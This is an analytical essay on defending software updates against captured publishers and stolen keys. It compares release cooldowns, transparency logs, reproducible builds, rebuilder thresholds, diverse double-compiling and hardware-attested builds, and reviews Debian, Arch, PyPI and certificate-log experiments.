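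The best evidence that waiting before installing new releases works comes from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026). The paper reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. The wait has to be strict, however. By default, recent versions of the package manager pnpm wait one day but install a release less than a day old if no older one meets the request.

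Earlier reviews had similar findings. In eight of the ten attacks examined by William Woodruff, a prominent advocate of cooldowns, the attacker had less than a week before detection, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents in which a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. GitHub also warns that cooldowns do little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a project's own maintainers or a compromised build system.

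Those exceptions are the cases most like a captured publisher. Intruders carried out most of the attacks that waiting would have stopped, and the real owner or the registry could shut them out once someone raised the alarm. The samples also contain only attacks that people discovered, which makes exposure look faster than it is. For intruders, the samples support roughly the 12-hour row of the table, but they give little reason to expect the same speed against a captor who can prepare an inconspicuous change and answer questions about it in the publisher's name.

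Cal Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on others to install first and get hacked. If everyone waited, there would be no early victims to raise the alarm, and exposure might take longer. In *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, Brockmeier (2026) reports Woodruff's reply that security companies have a financial incentive to find malware as quickly as possible. They can scan a package without waiting for a victim. That is more reassuring for a popular open-source library than for an obscure commercial program, which fewer companies will examine.

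Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry holds each new release for public inspection before distributing it. A log with an enforced wait would have much the same effect. Paterson argues that a queue also makes stolen credentials less valuable, because the real maintainers could receive notice of the pending release and object to it. The notice doesn't help if the publisher is the captor, because the captor would be the one receiving it.

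### The cost to security fixes

A waiting period also delays genuine security fixes. If the new release is public during the wait, attackers can compare it with the old one, work out which flaw it repairs, and exploit that flaw on machines that are not yet allowed to install the fix. One of Brockmeier's readers pointed out that language models have made this much easier. Logging only the file's hash during the wait would hide the fix from attackers, but monitors would be unable to inspect the file.

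Many systems are already so slow to receive fixes that three more days would hardly matter. *Aftershock* (2026) reports that fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of Android, took a median of 181 days to reach the firmware of Google's Pixel phones. In *Who Patches the Lightning Network?*, Kumar (2026) found that half of the computers studied running LND, a program for a Bitcoin payment network, upgraded within 88 days of a release. Two months after LND's developers disclosed a batch of vulnerabilities in August 2026, 71% of the machines exposed at the time were still running an affected version. But these figures are a poor guide to a browser that normally updates itself within a day. With a three-day delay, its users would lose most of the benefit of a quick fix when attackers were most likely to be looking for unpatched machines.

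One compromise is to exempt urgent fixes. Nesbitt reports that Dependabot and two other tools, Renovate and Hex, can lift the wait when someone publishes a security advisory about the version a user would otherwise keep. Advisories are often late, though. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) found that GitHub reviewed advisories from projects on its own platform a median of two days after the fix came out. For advisories imported from the US National Vulnerability Database, the median was 28 days. If the wait is three days, an exemption that depends on GitHub's review would therefore typically save about a day for advisories from GitHub projects and nothing for imported ones.

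Captors could also use the exemption. Brockmeier's readers disagreed about whether an attacker would risk labeling a malicious release as a security fix. One said that anyone can obtain a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, and another replied that an attacker would not want the attention. The reply is fairly convincing for an attacker who has taken over a small library, but a large publisher issues security fixes so often that one more would not stand out. Letting outside reviewers grant the exemption after seeing the fix would be safer, though they would have to be available at short notice and trusted with details of unpatched flaws.

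### Who can recognise a bad entry

A publisher can catch a key thief by comparing its own list of releases with the log. An automated monitor can do this without anyone examining the code.

If the publisher is the captor, outsiders have no independent list to compare with the log, but they can still look for unusual releases, such as two different files with the same version number. The CoSi paper notes that witnesses may not know which of two conflicting files is good, but they can make the conflict public.

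The lack of an independent list causes problems even when the publisher is honest. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional pnpm rule that refuses a release if the evidence of how it was published is weaker than for an earlier one. A thief working outside a project's usual automated process might leave weaker evidence. The rule blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. Fourteen of those failures came from a single release, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand and that pnpm flagged as a "possible package takeover".

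The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks, but the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding the missing evidence. Santos-Grueiro also counted 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through the projects' own approved automated process, and the rule flagged none of them. These are the closest cases in his data to a captured publisher, and because their evidence was in order, they could be detected only by their content.

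A careful captor will also avoid odd version numbers. It can send everyone the same file and write the malicious code to activate only on chosen machines. The log then shows one normal release, and exposure depends on somebody finding the harmful code. Ford accepted this limit, citing a backdoor in Juniper's network equipment to show that such flaws can go unnoticed for years. In the model, *D* may be long, but the captor cannot be sure of that while the file remains public.

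Someone also has to fund or carry out the search. Kuppusamy and Moore (2020) argue in *Contrasting Transparent Logs and The Update Framework* that outside auditing does not scale to small projects, which have few users with the time or money to do it. A captor choosing among publishers may therefore do best to target a little-known program that runs on important machines.

### Secret orders and captors who do not hide

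A government can forbid a publisher to discuss an order, but the gag does not bind a researcher in another country, who can question an unusual log entry without knowing the order exists. If the publisher cannot explain the entry, its silence will add to the suspicion. This is a good reason to choose monitors and witnesses in several jurisdictions.

However, the company could respond to suspicion by calling the release an internal test, or by saying nothing and waiting for interest to fade. A government could also order the company to put the backdoor in the release that everyone receives, which would leave no unusual log entry to explain. Enforced logging would still rule out the most covert option, a doctored update that only the target sees.

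Exposure does not deter captors who have no interest in secrecy. In cryptography, the *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) distinguishes covert adversaries from malicious ones, who have no motive to hide and can therefore do more. Someone who wants to wipe an enemy's computers during a war, or to extort money by locking them, may even welcome publicity. Against such captors, the only part of the scheme that could help is a delay before release during which an outside party can block it.

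Blame can also fall on the wrong party. A log proves which key signed a malicious file, so the publisher's reputation suffers immediately, while the thief or government behind the file may remain unidentified. Fear of exposure then gives the publisher a reason to guard its keys and resist orders, but deters the captor much less.

### Repair through a captured channel

Exposing a malicious update does not remove it. The usual way to repair millions of machines is to send them another update, but the captor controls the channel it would have to come through. The captor can refuse to issue a repair or send another malicious release instead. It may already have used the first malicious update to switch off the updater.

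Kuppusamy and Moore compare logs with The Update Framework, a system for distributing software safely even after attackers have stolen some of its keys. A log preserves the release history and helps auditors find a bad release, but has no built-in way to recover. The Update Framework keeps its most important keys offline. If attackers steal an everyday signing key, administrators can use the offline keys to tell clients to trust a replacement, without first issuing new software. A log operator whose signing key is stolen may have to sign with both the old key and the new one for a while so that older clients keep working. Kuppusamy and Moore recommend using the two systems together.

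Recovery with offline keys helps against a thief because the threat model assumes that the attacker does not have those keys. But an owner or government that controls the whole organisation can use them too. Recovery would then require someone outside the publisher, such as an operating-system maker that blocks the program or an app store that withdraws it. Users could also remove the program and install a replacement, perhaps an independent version built from the last trusted source code. None of these steps recovers messages that a spy has already copied.

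The log makes such a rescue easier by showing which files the publisher signed and in what order. If investigators can work out when the capture began, they can identify the last release before it and check machines for anything later. Many updaters block older versions, though, so the owner may still have to reinstall that release by hand. If the captured publisher also makes the operating system, the owner needs a clean system from another source that the machine will accept.

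## Theory: what a matching rebuild proves

Monitors can learn from a log that a captor's release exists, but they may have only the binary, which is much harder to examine than source code. Reproducible builds let them establish which source the binary came from, so they can read that instead. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), the organised effort began in 2013 with a session that Jérémy Bobbio, known as Lunar, held at Debian's conference. Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance had made trust in software an urgent concern.

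### Same inputs, same bytes

*Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* (Cascadian, 2026) gives the standard definition: a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified artifacts bit for bit. The environment includes the compiler and the exact version of every library the build uses. An almost identical artifact does not count, because its hash would differ.

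Ordinary builds often fail this test because details of the build machine or the time of the build end up in the output. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) lists several causes, including timestamps, folder paths and the order in which the file system lists files. The Reproducible Builds project (2025), which coordinates much of this work, listed a month's fixes that also dealt with process numbers, random folder names and tasks running in parallel.

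| What differs | How it reaches the output | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A tool stamps the file with the current time | Give every tool the same fixed date |
| Build path | Debugging data includes the folder's name | Use the same folder, or remove the path |
| File order | The file system lists files in no fixed order | Sort the files first |
| Random values | A tool uses a random name or number | Remove the value or fix it |

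Some randomness in builds is deliberate. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in April that some Rust programs embed random bytes as a secret seed, to protect against inputs designed to slow them down. The developer kpcyrd pointed out that the seed is not really secret when everyone downloads the same binary.

Signatures are harder to handle. Phone firmware may contain a boot loader that the publisher signs partway through the build, and Hugenroth and colleagues note that common signature schemes become unsafe if their random numbers are predictable. App stores can also alter files. In 2025 a developer of the messaging app Signal reported that Google Play was adding attributes to some of the app's files, so Signal's comparison script would have to ignore them. A captor could try to hide a change in whatever such a script ignores.

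### Recreating the environment

To fix the date, developers set a variable called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which build tools can use instead of the clock. Fixing the date may not be enough to make builds match. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Who's reproducing the reproducible images* (2026), two builds of the same small system image, both with the date set to 28 February 2023, had different hashes, beginning 81ebf01e and 231a1e36.

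Dangerzone's *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026) explains how such differences arise. The package installer leaves log files behind, which the build can delete. The installer also takes the compiler from Debian's current archive, which may change before the next build. Installing from a dated snapshot of the archive prevents this.

Debian's build servers record the environment for each package in a .buildinfo file. But an engineer at Siemens found source packages on Debian's snapshot servers with the same name and version but different checksums, so the file may not show exactly which packages went into a build. Rebuilding without the file is even harder. *Towards Idempotent Rebuilds?* describes an attempt to rebuild popular Debian packages in a plain, fresh container. Relatively few matched, and the author could not yet tell whether the container caused the mismatches.

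### One package from start to finish

kpcyrd's *rebuilderd*, a program that checks Linux packages automatically, comes with a small Debian package called anarchism as an example. Checking version 15.3-3 works like this:

1. The rebuilder downloads the package and its .buildinfo file.
2. A tool such as debrebuild, by Schauer Marin Rodrigues, turns the .buildinfo file into instructions for the rebuild. It can also reuse the original folder path.
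3. The rebuilder fetches the source, installs the recorded versions of the build tools and runs the build.
4. The rebuilder hashes the result and compares it with the hash of the package that Debian distributes.
5. rebuilderd marks the package GOOD if the hashes match and BAD if they do not.

Because mismatched hashes don't show what caused the mismatch, the rebuilder can run diffoscope, which looks inside both files and shows where their contents differ. The difference may be a date on one line or an extra function that appears nowhere in the source.

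A matching rebuild shows that this source, built with these tools, produces this binary. A mismatch shows only that something differed, and ArchWiki lists three possible causes on Arch Linux: a bug in the rebuilding tools, a package that is not reproducible, or an original build that was not clean. kpcyrd warns that a failed rebuild is more likely to come from an unpredictable build process than from an attack.

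Suppose that 50 of 1,000 releases fail to match for innocent reasons and one fails because of tampering. Only one mismatch in 51 is then malicious, and investigators may stop looking before they reach it. If developers cut the innocent failures to two, one mismatch in three is malicious. Fixing innocent causes of mismatches, such as timestamps, therefore makes tampering easier to find. A captor could make it harder to find by making the program unreproducible several releases before the attack, perhaps with a random seed that has a plausible purpose.

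### Requiring several rebuilders

Most users will not rebuild their own software. Nikitin and colleagues cite a figure of 32 hours to build Tor Browser on a modern laptop. A client can instead require at least *k* of *n* rebuilders chosen by the user to sign the same hash.

An honest rebuilder signs only a hash that it produced itself. If an update needs *k* rebuilder signatures, a captor therefore needs *k* corrupt rebuilders as well as the publisher to pass off a binary that does not match its source. With a threshold of three out of five, that means three corrupt rebuilders. With the same threshold for witnesses, a captor needs only one corrupt witness to get two versions of a log accepted, because honest witnesses can unknowingly sign different versions. If three of the five rebuilders fail, whether by accident or on purpose, the update is also blocked.

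Tor Browser's developers argued in 2013 that no single build machine should be worth attacking. The Debian Wiki similarly argues that attackers have less incentive to tamper with a build if they must also compromise every machine that can check it. If someone captures the publisher, the protection depends entirely on how many of those other machines they can also compromise.

### A threshold on Debian

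The experimental tool repro-threshold applies this rule. kpcyrd (2025) introduced it in *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* as a way to install only software that "at least X of my N trusted rebuilders" have reproduced. It is now in Debian's testing branch, according to Debian Package Tracker's *rust-repro-threshold*.

In a demonstration that Reproducible Builds (2026) described in June, Debian's package manager, APT, passes every download through repro-threshold. The tool asks two independent rebuilders for a signed statement that they have reproduced the file, and allows the installation only if enough of them supply one. If the user requires both signatures, whoever has captured the release channel must also corrupt both rebuilders to get a tampered package installed. Every dependency of the requested package must also pass, so a single unreproducible library stops the installation.

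That strictness makes exceptions necessary. docs.rs' *repro-threshold 0.1.0* acknowledges that it is not yet practical to run a Debian or Arch computer on reproducible packages alone, so users can list packages to "blindly trust". kpcyrd gives the Linux kernel as an example. This is a large gap, because the kernel controls everything else on the machine and a captor would have strong reason to put malicious code there. Debian's unstable container image became fully reproducible in June 2026, but that doesn't close the gap, because a container uses the kernel of the machine it runs on.

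As with witnesses, one organisation may run several rebuilders. kpcyrd (2026) gave an example of three server addresses with only two operators in *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released (also, debian:sid container userland 100% reproducible)*, and had not found a reliable way to detect shared operators automatically. Even a single corrupt rebuilder learns something useful, because it can see which packages a user wants.

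Sometimes a package can no longer be rebuilt, for instance because an old tool is unavailable. In *Grep not actually reproducible on Arch* (cen, 2026), kpcyrd explained to cen that the guarantee still holds if enough honest rebuilders matched the package when it came out. However, the user cannot repeat the proof for an auditor. cen suggested comparing rebuilders' results every day and treating any disagreement as a warning sign. This would help find a corrupt rebuilder even when the client's threshold had already protected the user.

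### When every rebuilder makes the same mistake

If the captor puts a backdoor in the published source code, honest rebuilders will reproduce the backdoored binary exactly and sign it. Rebuilders also need to build from the same source that reviewers read, rather than from a separate release archive like the one that hid part of the xz backdoor in 2024.

The build tools can be malicious too. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that added a backdoor when it compiled a security-sensitive program. It also added the code for both tricks to any new copy of itself that it compiled. Thompson could then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source, and the compiler would still pass it on to every later version. Nobody could find it by reading the source, and rebuilders who started from the same compiler would all get the same backdoored result.

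*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem extends beyond compilers. In the Linux distribution NixOS, one tampered copy of an ordinary build utility put a harmless marker into 3,790 of the 3,791 programs tested, all built from unmodified source.

David A. Wheeler's answer to Thompson, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler. Call the suspect compiler *A*, its published source *s* and the second compiler *T*:

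1. *T* compiles *s*, which gives a new compiler, *A*₁. Its bytes differ from *A*'s because *T* translates code in its own way, but it should behave exactly as *s* specifies.
2. *A*₁ compiles *s* again, which gives *A*₂.
3. The tester compares *A*₂ with *A*.

If *A* has not been tampered with and originally compiled itself from *s*, *A* and *A*₂ are identical, because *A* and *A*₁ follow the same rules when they translate *s*. If *A* contains Thompson's hidden code and *T* does not, *A*₂ lacks that code and the comparison fails. The compiler has to be reproducible, or harmless differences would also make the comparison fail. A captor can pass the test only by putting compatible hidden code in both *A* and *T*.

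Wheeler's method replaces only the compiler, though. In Malka and colleagues' attack, the tampered utility processes the output of both compilers, so comparing the results does not reveal the tampering.

A more thorough remedy is to start the build from fewer and smaller ready-made programs. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out that compilers normally come from an earlier compiler binary, so someone has to trust the first one. NixOS starts from about twenty ready-made programs. GNU Guix, a similar distribution, starts from a few hundred bytes, which a determined person can check by hand, and builds everything else from source in stages. The later stages contain far more code, including compiler and library versions that one of the developers calls ancient, and the processor running the build still has to run it correctly.

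### Two designs that join both checks

Rebuilders cannot tell whether everyone else received the same source, so they also need a transparency log. Two designs from 2017 combine rebuilding with a log, each at a different point in the release.

CHAINIAC, by Nikitin and colleagues, requires independent rebuilds before anyone can install an update. A required number of developers first sign the source and binaries. Witnesses check those signatures, and some also rebuild the binaries from source. If enough witnesses approve, they jointly sign the release and add it to a public log. Clients accept only releases with that joint signature, so outsiders have actually rebuilt each accepted release, rather than merely being able to.

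CHAINIAC needs at least 3*f* + 1 witnesses to tolerate *f* bad ones, so with 16 witnesses it can tolerate five, and a release needs 11 signatures. In a test with more than a hundred rebuilders, each took about five minutes on average to approve a Debian package, mostly to build it. Larger programs would take much longer, and a slow build delays everyone's update.

*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes a system for APT that lets updates go out immediately. Clients check that a release is in the log, and monitors rebuild the changed packages afterwards, so a destructive update could do its damage before the monitors finish. The log stores the source packages as well as their hashes, so a captor cannot log a release and then withhold its source. Two years of Debian updates came to 396 GB.

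Hof and Carle also described a "hidden version" attack, which follows all the logging rules. The captor logs a malicious version 1.2.1 and a clean version 1.3.0, but sends 1.2.1 only to the victim. Everyone else receives 1.3.0 immediately afterwards, so they are unlikely to see the malicious version. A maintainer might notice the extra entry, but a malicious maintainer would not report it.

Hof and Carle propose defending against this by publishing releases at fixed intervals, or by raising an alarm when two come unusually close together. Investigators can then rebuild the suspicious package. If the binary does not match, the archive, which compiles Debian's packages, is to blame. If it does match, the backdoor must be in the source, and the source's signature identifies the maintainer whose key approved it.

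To prevent split views, their system submits each of the log's checkpoints to a second log with a different operator. The client confirms that the second log contains the checkpoint it received, so a checkpoint from a false version of the log made for one victim would also appear there. A monitor reads all of the first log's checkpoints in the second log and checks that they belong to one history. Not every client has to check the second log, because the first log's operator cannot tell which ones will. The protection fails if the two operators collude.

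The system would also have raised many false alarms. When Hof and Carle replayed 3,010 Debian releases from 2015 to 2017, only 1,717 had no unexpected problems with version numbers. Several hundred binary packages at a time had no matching source in the release. A captor's irregular release would have been easy to miss among so many accidental errors.

### Hardware that vouches for a build

Verifying an attested build does not require repeating it. The build runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a statement about the software it loaded. In Hugenroth and colleagues' design, a protected program records the source's hash before the build starts. The build runs in a separate sandbox, so malicious build scripts cannot change that record. The hardware then signs the hashes of the source and the artifact,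 along with the identity of the system that ran the build.

The result is a provenance attestation that clients can check almost instantly. The build does not have to be deterministic. Hugenroth and colleagues used their system on five Debian packages that were not yet reproducible. The system took 42 seconds to start, and builds took about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stronger sandbox.

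| | Rebuilders | Attested build |
|---|---|---|
| No longer trusted | The publisher's build server and its operators | The same |
| Trusted instead | Enough independent rebuilders | The chipmaker and the security of its hardware |
| Unpredictable builds | Do not match | Work |
| Closed source | Rebuilders need access to the code | Works, but outsiders still cannot read the code |
| Compiler with a hidden backdoor | Matches if all rebuilders use it | Gets a valid attestation |
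| Malicious source | Matches | Gets a valid attestation |

Trusting the hardware is a particular problem when the captor controls the build servers. Arko and Asad (2026) exclude invasive physical attacks from their threat model in *Kettle*, a paper on their company's attested build system. A captured publisher that owns its build servers can open them and try such attacks for as long as it likes. Using another company's machines would make this harder, though a government might be able to give orders to both companies, or to the chipmaker.

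Clients also have to know what the attested system contains. Arko and Asad make theirs reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it from public source and check its identity. This is still rare. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of 115 systems using trusted execution environments were not reproducible. Without reproducibility, the hardware may correctly report which software it loaded, but outsiders cannot check which source code that software was built from.

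Attestation can still provide information that a rebuild does not. Muto and Suzaki (2026), in *Attestable Build Chain*, note that rebuilding compares outputs but does not show how the original build ran. Their system records which files the build used, which could expose an unexpected compiler to someone who knew which one to expect. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores using a mathematical proof to show that a specific compiler turned a given source into the binary. Such a proof would remove the need to trust the hardware, but the compiler could still be malicious.

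Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the same reproducible build on hardware from three vendors, such as Intel, AMD and Arm. If the client requires all three results to match, one honest vendor is enough, and the user does not need to know which one. All three machines would use the same source and compiler, so those would still need separate checks.

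## Experiments: can software be rebuilt, and are logs read?

When a rebuilt package differs from the released one, the mismatch points to tampering only if an untampered release would have matched. Volunteers have rebuilt tens of thousands of released packages to see how many match. A log entry exposes whoever has captured the release channel only if somebody reads it, and researchers have tested for readers by planting bait in public logs and timing the first visitors.

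### Debian's two tests

Debian has one of the longest records of testing whether builds are reproducible. Holger Levsen, one of its developers, began automatic tests in September 2014, according to Reproducible Builds. A server built each package twice and compared the results. Between the two builds it changed the clock and the order of the files, and later also the user, group and host names. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, calls this a "stress test", which looks for anything that could make a build vary. By May 2026 developers had fixed 4,347 bugs related to reproducibility, according to Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk at a Debian conference in Hamburg.

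The stress test compares two of the tester's own builds, so it would not detect a doctored package on Debian's download servers. A newer service, reproduce.debian.net, could detect one because it has used rebuilderd since 2024 to check the binary packages that Debian distributes.

The rebuilder's environment never exactly matches the original. Debian's *Reproducible builds* lists the differences that package maintainers should expect, including the clock, processor, memory, kernel version and file order. A package fails if any of these affects its contents. Gevers acknowledges that some people call the newer test easy, but argues that it tests what matters to users, which is whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they actually run.

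Reproducible Builds reports that 96.9% of packages in trixie, Debian's current stable release, were reproducible in the stress test on amd64, the usual processor type for PCs. Levsen's figure from reproduce.debian.net was 95.6%. The gap is hard to interpret because the stress test covers all source packages, while Levsen's 95.6% covers only packages compiled specifically for amd64. A typical PC also has packages that work on any processor, such as scripts and documentation, and Levsen gives a separate, lower figure of 91.7% for those.

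| Part of Debian, May 2026 | Match, amd64 | Failing sources | Match, any processor | Failing sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forky (the next release) | 97.2% | 512 | 98.3% | 419 |
| trixie (the stable release) | 95.6% | 803 | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| trixie-proposed-updates | 85.0% | 19 | 91.6% | 9 |
| trixie-backports | 83.5% | 32 | 79.5% | 53 |
| trixie-security | 82.7% | 15 | 82.9% | 17 |

On amd64, security updates have the lowest reproducibility rate. Users are under the most pressure to install these releases quickly, so a captor might most like to imitate them. But the 15 failing sources make up 17.3% of the total, which implies only about 87 sources, so fixing five failures would raise the rate to more than 88%. Backports, which are newer versions of programs for users of the stable release, do almost as badly, so the cause may have little to do with security fixes as such.

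Comparisons over time also need care. Reproducible Builds notes that the stress test stopped varying the path of the build folder in early 2024, so some of the apparent progress since then may come from an easier test. The rates also drift. Two snapshots of the stress test's results for forky, both from Reproducible Builds, show 96.3% and 95.4%.

### What a strict rule would block

In his talk, Levsen showed the result for an example computer with 2,268 packages. All but 60 were reproducible, or 97.35%. A rule of installing only reproduced packages would have blocked those 60 and everything that depends on them.

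A new installation would fail the rule more often than a single package would, because installing one program can bring in dozens of libraries and repro-threshold requires all of them to pass. If each package had an independent 97.35% chance of passing, an installation of 20 packages would succeed about 58% of the time, and one of 50 packages about 26%. These figures are only a rough guide, because many programs share the same libraries and so their failures are not independent.

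The choice is harder for security updates. At the rate Levsen found for trixie-security, a strict rule would hold back about one in six packages, leaving users on versions with publicly known flaws. Most people would make an exception for those packages, and a captor could then attack them without corrupting a rebuilder.

There are also few rebuilders. Levsen counted five or six for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He asked his audience to set up more, since otherwise they would have to trust him entirely. Using transparency logs to share and compare the rebuilders' results was still future work.

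### Nix, Arch and Android

Nix, the package system behind NixOS, records a package's build environment precisely. Julien Malka and two colleagues studied a decade of its packages and could recreate almost all of the old environments. According to Reproducible Builds' summary of their report, the share of packages that matched bit for bit rose from a substantially lower level in the early years to as much as 93% in 2024. Recreating the environment was therefore not enough to make packages match, and developers still had to remove dates and other variable details from the builds.

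In November 2023, 75.8% of Arch Linux packages were reproducible, compared with 95.2% for the Debian release of the time, according to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*. Those figures are out of date, but the paper also shows that a rebuilder needs little equipment. The researchers, at two Swiss institutions, ran theirs on a refurbished PC with 16 GB of memory and rented more powerful machines for the initial round of builds, though building every official package takes at least 32 GB.

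In June 2026, 66.7% of the apps in the Android app repository IzzyOnDroid were reproducible. The repository had also added an independent builder, so that a second party can confirm that a rebuilt app matches the released one. Users of one client, Neo Store, can choose to see only reproducible apps.

Software also gets harder to rebuild as it ages. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, another Android repository, had confirmed as reproducible when it published them between 2018 and 2026. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that 83% could still be built and that 94% of those still matched, so about 78% of the original results could be repeated. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. Investigators who begin to suspect a publisher years after its capture may therefore have to rely on results that rebuilders recorded at the time.

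### Python packages and OSS Rebuild

Linux distributions can set rules for how their packages are built, but public registries such as PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, accept files that strangers have built on their own machines. Google's OSS Rebuild, which Reproducible Builds (2025) covered as a new project in July 2025, tries to rebuild registry packages without the publisher's help.

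Jens Dietrich and colleagues examined 12,180 popular PyPI releases. Only 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's results were identical to the published files, and the figure for a similar tool, macaron, was 15.4%. The researchers then wrote a program, daleq4py, that ignores differences its rules classify as harmless. Among OSS Rebuild's results built from equivalent source, it classified 78.9% as equivalent to the published package.

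The higher figure makes rebuilding far more useful on PyPI, but the results are somewhat less certain, because a captor can read the rules and look for a harmful change that they allow.

Part of the problem is that Python has no agreed method for reproducing builds. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, thinks the packaging tools could record enough information to make rebuilding possible without extra work from publishers. Even a partial record would help, because investigators could search it for a build tool later found to be compromised.

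A rebuilder also has to find the right source. Projects usually label the version of the source that goes with each release, but in a Chinese Academy of Sciences study of 2,984 popular PyPI packages, methods that relied on those labels failed for about 15%. Sorting out the failures by hand would have meant auditing more than 10.3 million recorded changes, but comparing file contents reduced that to fewer than 65,000. A captured publisher benefits from a vague link between source and release because the publisher can blame a mismatch on the rebuilder's choice of source.

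### Signal and the Play Store

Builds can fail the comparison even when the publisher has made no mistake. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in October that Google Play had broken Signal's reproducible builds by adding attributes to the app's files. A user who compared the app with a build from source would have seen a mismatch, although the cause was apparently innocent.

Someone noticed the change, which suggests that a few people do check Signal. The change also shows that the store can alter files after the publisher has finished with them, so users depend on it not to add something more harmful than an attribute.

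### Has a mismatch ever exposed an attack?

No rebuild mismatch appears to have exposed a real attack so far. The security problems that have come to light this way were mistakes.

The Swiss rebuilder for Arch Linux found a fault in 16 packages related to Certbot, a program that obtains certificates for websites. The build script chose a library using the old version number and only then updated the number, so the official packages recorded the wrong library version. In Debian, reproducibility testing revealed that the gbrowse package shipped with a login secret that outsiders could predict. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in August that a package that stopped being reproducible that year had led developers to a fault in the policies of AppArmor, which restricts what programs on Linux may do.

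These cases show that people do investigate some mismatches and that the investigations can uncover flaws nobody was looking for. They provide little evidence of how the method would perform against a captor. Attackers may have avoided software that outsiders rebuild, or put malicious code in the source. A rebuilder may also have already flagged a tampered package that nobody has investigated. In forky, such a package would be one of several hundred that fail.

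A mismatch is easier to notice in a package whose rebuilds have always matched, and Debian now keeps packages with new mismatches out of its testing branch. A patient attacker who controls the release channel could still choose a package whose rebuilds have never matched.

To test the method, Yiseul Choi and colleagues tampered with software and its list of components in an experiment with 100 container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of programs. Comparing hashes with those of a locally rebuilt copy exposed changes that signature checks missed. The reproducibility rates don't measure how many users, or their updaters, make any such comparison before installing.

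### Bait in the certificate logs

Most of the experiments on log readers concern Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) describes a test with 11 web addresses that each contained 12 random characters and that nobody had any reason to visit. The researchers revealed the addresses only by obtaining certificates for them, which then appeared in the logs. They also ran the server that translates the addresses into network locations, so they could see who looked them up.

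The first lookups arrived between 73 seconds and a little over three minutes after each log entry. Web connections took longer, arriving after roughly one to two hours at nine of the addresses and after several days at the other two.

Lookups for all 11 addresses came from networks belonging to Google, Amazon and the hosting companies 1&1 and DigitalOcean. That does not identify the readers, because anyone can rent a server from Amazon or send lookups through Google's public service. One frequent visitor, Deteque, was a division of the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, which had a professional interest in new addresses. Another visitor probed 30 ports, the numbered entry points where a computer accepts connections, from a network with a reputation for ignoring complaints. The researchers thought this visitor was probably malicious.

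Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis ran a much larger experiment, published in 2022 as *Uninvited Guests*. They recorded more than 1.5 million requests from 31,898 network addresses, according to the paper's *Artifact Appendix*, and found that the automated visitors fell into groups that looked for different kinds of website.

A captor therefore cannot expect an entry in a busy public log to go unread. But the visitors may have wanted only to index new websites or break into them, not to catch a dishonest certificate issuer. They also had nothing to report, because the researchers owned the domains and had ordered the certificates. To test whether monitors would report a bad certificate, someone would have to log one that the domain's owner had not ordered, with permission from everyone except the monitors, and wait for a complaint. The equivalent test for software would be to log an unexplained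 release signed with a well-known publisher's key.

The 2018 paper also describes a direct search for suspicious entries. Using simple text searches and some manual inspection, the researchers found more than 126,000 potential phishing domains, about half of which imitated Apple. Outsiders could do this without Apple's help because certificates contain readable names, whereas release logs that list only hashes can't be searched this way.

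### Do monitors find everything?

Reading every certificate log was already too much work for most website owners in 2018. In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) calculated that even the smallest adequate set of logs grew by about 28 GB a day. Owners therefore relied on monitoring services that read the logs and answered searches.

Li and colleagues tested five of these services in October 2018. They searched for the certificates of 6,000 websites, the 1,000 most popular and 5,000 chosen at random from the top million, and collected about three million certificates. None of the services returned a complete set for every website, and for some websites even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete. If a monitor misses a fraudulent certificate, its presence in the log does not help the website's owner.

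The result is disputed. Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked a certificate-log mailing list whether anyone had a remedy. Andrew Ayer, who founded SSLMate, one of the five services, replied that the researchers had read only the first page of his service's multi-page answers. He said they had also counted as missing certificates that browsers would reject, and preliminary versions that SSLMate deliberately omits because it lists the final ones. According to Ayer, they could not name any valid certificate that was missing.

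Ayer has a commercial interest in SSLMate, but his objections are specific and he offered to share the correspondence. His objections cast serious doubt on the result for SSLMate but mostly don't address the other four services. He also confirmed that SSLMate restricts searches of some very large domains unless the customer arranges access. Another participant, Matt Palmer, thought that anyone who needs complete results should get a contract that promises them.

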